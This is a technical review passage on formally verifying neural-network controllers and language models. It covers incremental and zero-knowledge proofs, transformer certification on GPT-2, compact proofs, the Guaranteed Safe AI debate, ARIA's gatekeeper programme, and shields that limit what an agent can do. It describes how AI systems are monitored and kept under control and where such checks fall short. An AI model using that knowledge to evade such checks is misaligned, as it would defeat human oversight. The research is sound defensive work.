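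Regulators already accept some statistical evidence of this kind. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, prepared for EASA's assessment of a change to ACAS Xa, describes simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The results are only as reliable as the simulations' model of European air traffic, which was built from more than 12 million hours of flight data, or about one recorded hour for every 2,500 simulated hours.

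A regulator might well prefer statistical evidence for a large vision system, because current verifiers cannot handle such a system and nobody can define its inputs exactly. Statistics also suit a rule that limits how often something happens. A proof is better where an adversary can choose the input, or where the acceptable failure rate is too low to measure.

Proofs and test results can also be combined. Levy and Perl calculate total risk by multiplying the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs, then adding the results. A proof can reduce one condition's contribution to zero, provided its assumptions hold. If a proof covers 99% of operation and tests put the failure rate in the remaining 1% at no more than one in 10,000, the overall rate is at most one in a million.

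### Proofs after an update

A developer who retrains a network needs a new proof, but much of the earlier work may still be useful. Branch-and-bound verifiers spend much of their time finding which splits help. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that saves the splits from the first proof, removes those that helped little, and starts from the rest when verifying the updated network.

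In the original proof for the brake controller with two ReLU units, the verifier first tried to bound the output over the whole input range, failed, and then split unit a. Suppose retraining changes unit b from ReLU(x − 0.5) to ReLU(x − 0.48). The verifier can start with unit a already split and find that y is 0 in one case and at most 0.48 in the other, so it calculates two bounds instead of three. The method is sound because the verifier calculates every bound afresh for the new network, so a poor choice of split can slow verification but cannot produce a false proof.

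Ugare and colleagues' tool was on average 2.4 times faster than verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu networks. The largest speedup was 43 times. The old and new networks must have the same structure, so the method suits fine-tuning or reduced numerical precision. *MUC-G4* (2025) addresses compressed networks, including those with connections removed. It reuses contradictions from the original proof to shorten the new search.

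Other methods reuse work between different questions about one unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores combinations of on and off units that no input in the range being checked can produce. If a combination is impossible for every x between −1 and 1, it is also impossible between −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier can skip it when checking the narrower range. The paper reports speedups of up to 1.9 times. Changing the weights could make a stored combination possible, so the stored combinations do not carry over to a retrained network.

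Reusing proofs can also make verification slower. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied "templates", sets of values partway through a network that a verifier has already proved safe. If a new question leads to values inside a template, the verifier can stop there. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template comes after the second, and building and searching templates adds 10% to the work. Each match saves five-sevenths of the work on that question, so if 60% of questions match, the verifier runs about 1.5 times faster. If only 10% match, it runs about 3% slower. Das and colleagues found that matches are rare when different questions leave different units undecided. Their tool predicts this and turns templates off where they would not help. On average, it was only 1.13 times faster than an earlier way of using templates.

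An auditor is unlikely to care much about such speedups for small controllers, because current tools already verify many ACAS Xu properties in seconds. Reviewing the specification, the plant model and the rest of the assurance case takes far longer. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) give conditions under which an earlier result still applies after fine-tuning, or after new data enlarge the set of inputs, both of which also affect the wider assurance case. Engineers can check these conditions by analyzing only a small part of the network.

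Another approach is to prove in advance which updates are safe. Suppose a taxiing controller commands −w·x, where x is the aircraft's position relative to the centre line and training sets the weight w. With a decision every half second in still air, the next position is (1 − 0.5w)·x, so the aircraft never moves further from the centre line if w is between 0 and 4. After proving this once, the developers can change w freely within that range. For a real network, the range becomes a box that sets limits for each of thousands of weights. Anisimov and colleagues calculate such a box and, after each training step, move any weight outside it back to the edge. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies the same idea to other kinds of network, including large pretrained models during fine-tuning. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) attaches a certificate to each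 verified property and preserves the property through retraining, with tests that include ACAS Xu.

This would suit an audit well, because the regulator could approve a range of updates instead of one fixed set of weights. But Anisimov and colleagues tested their method only on small grid worlds, in which an agent has to avoid holes in the ice or poisoned apples. Developers must list every unsafe action in advance, and the guarantee covers only the original task, so it does not protect against new hazards that appear when the environment changes.

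### Proofs that hide the weights

If a company is unwilling to show its network to a customer or an outside auditor, it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the network has a certain property without revealing its weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a code computed from the weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the company cannot later find different weights that match it. The company then produces a proof that the committed weights have the property, which anyone can check with a short program.

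*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this to CROWN, a method that bounds a network with straight lines. Its system, PANDA, runs CROWN in the ordinary way and then proves that each step was correct, which takes less computation than running the whole method inside the cryptographic system. For example, CROWN has to search for a line that stays above a smooth S-shaped activation function over an interval, but the proof only has to show that the chosen line does so. The gap between the line and the curve can be smallest only at the ends of the interval or where their slopes match. Their slopes match at no more than two points, so it is enough to check those points and the two ends.

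These are the average results on a single processor core:

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander policy, 64 units per hidden layer | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| Digit classifier, 2.9 million parameters, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digit classifier, 2.9 million parameters, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

An earlier system of this kind could handle only about 100 parameters. Privacy still adds a lot of computing time, since CROWN alone takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on the lunar lander policy. Each proof covers only one small neighbourhood of inputs. If a developer had to cover an operating range with 10,000 neighbourhoods, proving them for this policy would take about four days on one core. The auditor would receive about 50 gigabytes of proofs and need four hours to check them.

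PANDA has technical limits too. It reveals the network's structure, and it proves robustness for a version of the network with numbers rounded to integer codes. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this rounding but did not prove a bound on it. Their experiments used variants of the cryptographic methods that do not hide the weights, and they estimate that full secrecy would multiply the proving time by a small constant. PANDA also lacks branch and bound, so it cannot prove every true property.

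The process around the proof needs as much care as the cryptography. If the company chooses which inputs the proofs cover, it can pick the ones where its network does well, so the auditor should choose them after the company has published its commitment and count any missing proof as a failure. Someone also has to confirm that the product runs the committed weights, because the company could otherwise prove a property of one network and sell another. One way to check is to recalculate the commitment from the memory of a device chosen at random.

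*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) handles cases where the inputs are also secret, such as a hospital's patient records. The hospital and the model's owner calculate the CROWN bounds together and learn only the final result. However, the method assumes that both follow the agreed procedure, and the result gives nobody else a reason to trust it. PANDA would be a better choice for an auditor who suspects the owner of cheating.

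Aviation and medical regulators can usually demand confidential design data, so they have little need for zero-knowledge proofs in an initial approval. The proofs are more useful to organizations that can't demand this data, such as an airline choosing between suppliers or a hospital checking that an update has kept a promised property.

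## Could the same proofs cover language models and other general-purpose agents?

A language model is also a trained network, and it acts as a policy when a developer lets it choose actions, such as running commands or sending emails. The methods for verifying controllers therefore apply to it in principle, but so far researchers have proved only narrow facts about small language models, usually for one prompt at a time.

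### What researchers have proved about transformers

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers mix information between tokens using an operation called attention. For each token, attention calculates weights that add up to 100% and uses them to average information from the text.

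Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Huang, Wei and colleagues address this in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* with adjustable linear bounds on the products. A verifier also loses precision if it bounds each token's share of attention separately. Suppose the first token's share lies between 45% and 70%, the second's between 20% and 50%, and the third's between 15% and 40%. These ranges alone allow the second token to overtake the first. But the shares must sum to 100%, and the first and third tokens take at least 45% and 15%, so the second can take at most 40% and can't overtake the first.

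*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this constraint to analyze GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, compared with fewer than 80,000 for the vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026.

The researchers asked whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings changes by up to 0.002. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that this token stays ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens. The number of certified prompts fell to 20 when they compared the token with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

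These changes are about 7% as large as the smallest change that swapping a token would cause. The original prompt is therefore the only text in the certified region that a user could type, and anyone can check that prompt by running the model once. The result is also not a strict proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimated one error term from samples and doubled it for safety.

Swapping words for synonyms is a more realistic change. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) certified transformers on long texts in which an attacker may swap every word for any of its synonyms. If 20 words have three synonyms each, there are about a trillion versions of the text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies synonym swaps in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and have a fixed-size memory. It certifies their answers about a document even after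 an endless stretch of neutral text. For some designs, that text has to repeat a 1,024-token passage. For two others, the method finds a box that the network's memory can never leave, much as a barrier function does for a controller. Both papers cover models that classify text, not models that write replies.

Other proofs concern the tools that auditors use to look inside a model. Researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one layer, because its active units are easier to label with human concepts. An auditor might block a request if the unit for "cultivating a pathogen" becomes active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far such imitations can differ from the real layers of GPT-2 around a given sentence. The differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Searches for bad inputs showed the same trend, so loose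 bounds don't explain it.

Retraining one imitation with the verifier's bounds in its objective cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active units provably stayed among the top 20. This is probably partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to small changes in wording. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff analyzed each layer separately, over a region built from sampled values. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one block of layers lies inside the region they analyzed for the next block. At the layer they retrained, the region was about five times too small.

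None of these results bounds how often a model writes something harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates statistical bounds on the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt. A bound for one prompt does not apply to the same request in different words.

### Compact proofs

Checking every prompt is impossible. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, which would take about 10^30 years to check at a billion a second. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box can do no better than this exhaustive check in the worst case. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works.

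In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on a task small enough to check completely. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. By studying the weights, they found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each step up in value multiplies the attention by about 3.4. With the numbers 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. If the other three were 45, it would get more than 99%.

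This explanation shortens the proof. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order. It also needs to consider only sequences with at most three distinct values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations. An even shorter proof relies on more of the explanation and avoids checking every combination of three. These are the averages for the 151 networks:

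| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three values | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the explanation is not exact. Every part of the network also produces small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 parts each add an error of 0.1 in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 1, but the proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge for the method, and the problem would probably be far worse in a model with many layers.

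Later work has used compact proofs more to judge explanations than to certify products. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up papers and describes the method as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited the largest-number transformer as the closest formal precedent for their work.

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite set of states that computer scientists already know how to analyze. Their translation covers a single attention layer and needs a table with a row for every short piece of text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, pieces of up to two tokens would already need 2.5 billion rows. They also provide a test of whether a model and an automaton produce similar text, but it relies on samples, so its result is statistical.

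### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposals aim to prove facts about an AI system's effects as well as its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) requires the world model, safety specification and verifier to together produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen.

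The taxiing controller is a small example. Its plant model is the world model, the specification is to stay within five metres of the centre line, and the barrier function provides the guarantee.

Critics such as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone could build an adequate world model for a general-purpose system. Social harms are especially difficult to model. Suppose an assistant drafts emails, and the specification requires that no reader lose money to fraud. Whether an email causes a loss depends on what the reader believes, whom they ask for advice and what they do next. Overestimating the possibilities doesn't help, because a model that allows every human reaction also allows a harmful reaction to any email, so the verifier would have to reject every email. To exclude some reactions, engineers would need evidence about how people behave, and that evidence is statistical. Advice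 on chemistry raises a similar problem for physical harms, since the danger depends on what the user does with the advice.

Proponents reply that the world model can be incomplete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. In the May 2026 research plan *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also suggests limiting how much the system raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If 1% of readers would lose money anyway and 1.1% do so after reading the email, the system is responsible for only the extra 0.1 percentage points. This is a fairer target, but someone still has to predict how readers will respond.

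The replies are convincing for systems with a limited task and measurable effects, such as balancing an electricity grid, but much weaker for an assistant that can discuss anything with anyone. Ammann's own plan suggests that for models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which means a verified model would contain no contradictions but could still make wrong predictions.

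### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The plan is part of a programme of the same name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, its leaders hoped to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. They also wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

Both parts of the plan have changed. The programme cancelled a strand that would have funded a team to develop machine learning for the project, because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had come to expect many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help (interview published by ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million set aside for the strand into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, the current director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become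 less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, still includes controllers, and one planned design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup, much like the simplex architecture. But its first aim is now to use AI to secure other systems, and their security is considerably easier to specify than the safety of a general-purpose AI.

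### What AI proof-writing changes

AI can now write mathematics in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Ladner and Althoff, for example, used AI to translate the proofs in their paper into Lean.

AI has also made very long proofs about software practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length as 180 million lines, about 1.5 million per library. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of the researchers behind compact proofs, took part in this work.

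AI could similarly help verify networks by searching for barrier functions or doing the slow analysis of weights that a compact proof needs. A small checker would then confirm the result. There might still be no short explanation of a large model's behavior, but AI would at least make more attempts practical.

However, GPT-2's prediction often changes when a user swaps one word for a synonym, so a better prover could only find more counterexamples. Developers would have to change the model before anyone could prove it robust to such swaps.

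AI also cannot settle what a proof should establish. Mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture states before anyone proves it, so they can trust a computer-checked proof without reading every line. Nobody has written an equivalent statement of what safety means for a general-purpose agent. An AI could draft one, but people would still have to decide which harms matter and how much risk to accept.

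Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Their employer works in formal verification and so has an interest in this conclusion, but their example supports it. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude to describe one of the company's software kits in formal languages, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Finding those bugs was useful, but it didn't show that the remaining code was correct.

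### Proofs about weights, code and interfaces

A proof about a program that a language model wrote is different from a proof about the model's weights. Suppose a model writes a GPU kernel, a small program that performs an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. If a checker accepts a proof that the kernel is correct, engineers can use the kernel without trusting the model, but the proof doesn't cover the next kernel the model writes.

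Proofs of this kind are already practical for some GPU kernels. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) tested models on 30 problems, with up to five attempts at each, and required separate proofs that the results were correct and that memory use was safe. The test took about 14 hours for one model and 9 for another, on a single workstation without a GPU. In *LARK* (2026), GLM 5.3 completed 19 of 24 proofs on the first level of tasks, while GPT-6 Luna completed 6. The other attempts ended when the model stopped without finishing or reached its spending limit, so a missing proof doesn't mean the kernel was wrong.

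Engineers can also check a model's output while the model is writing. *AGDecode* (2026) uses a solver to block tokens that would make a program unsafe. In one test, after a line that checked an array was removed, the system blocked the bracket that would have begun a read from that array. When the solver runs out of time, the system accepts the token provisionally and goes back if a later check fails. The program is therefore safe to run only after the last check succeeds.

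For an agent that takes actions, a restricted interface works like a shield. If a payment program rejects any transfer that would take the day's total above £100, engineers can prove from the program's code alone that the limit will hold, whatever the language model requests. The proof doesn't cover who receives the money, so the agent could still send £100 to the wrong person.

If a task is narrow, developers can sometimes check even the language model's own decisions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state of a task to a language model in words, record the action it chooses, and explore only the states that its actions can lead to. A standard program then checks the resulting states and transitions against a safety requirement. This works only if the number of states is manageable and the language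 model always gives the same answer to the same description. At 100 answers a second, a language model would need about four days to cover the 36.5 million grid points of the VerticalCAS Safety Net. Developers would also have to repeat the check if they changed the wording of the prompt.
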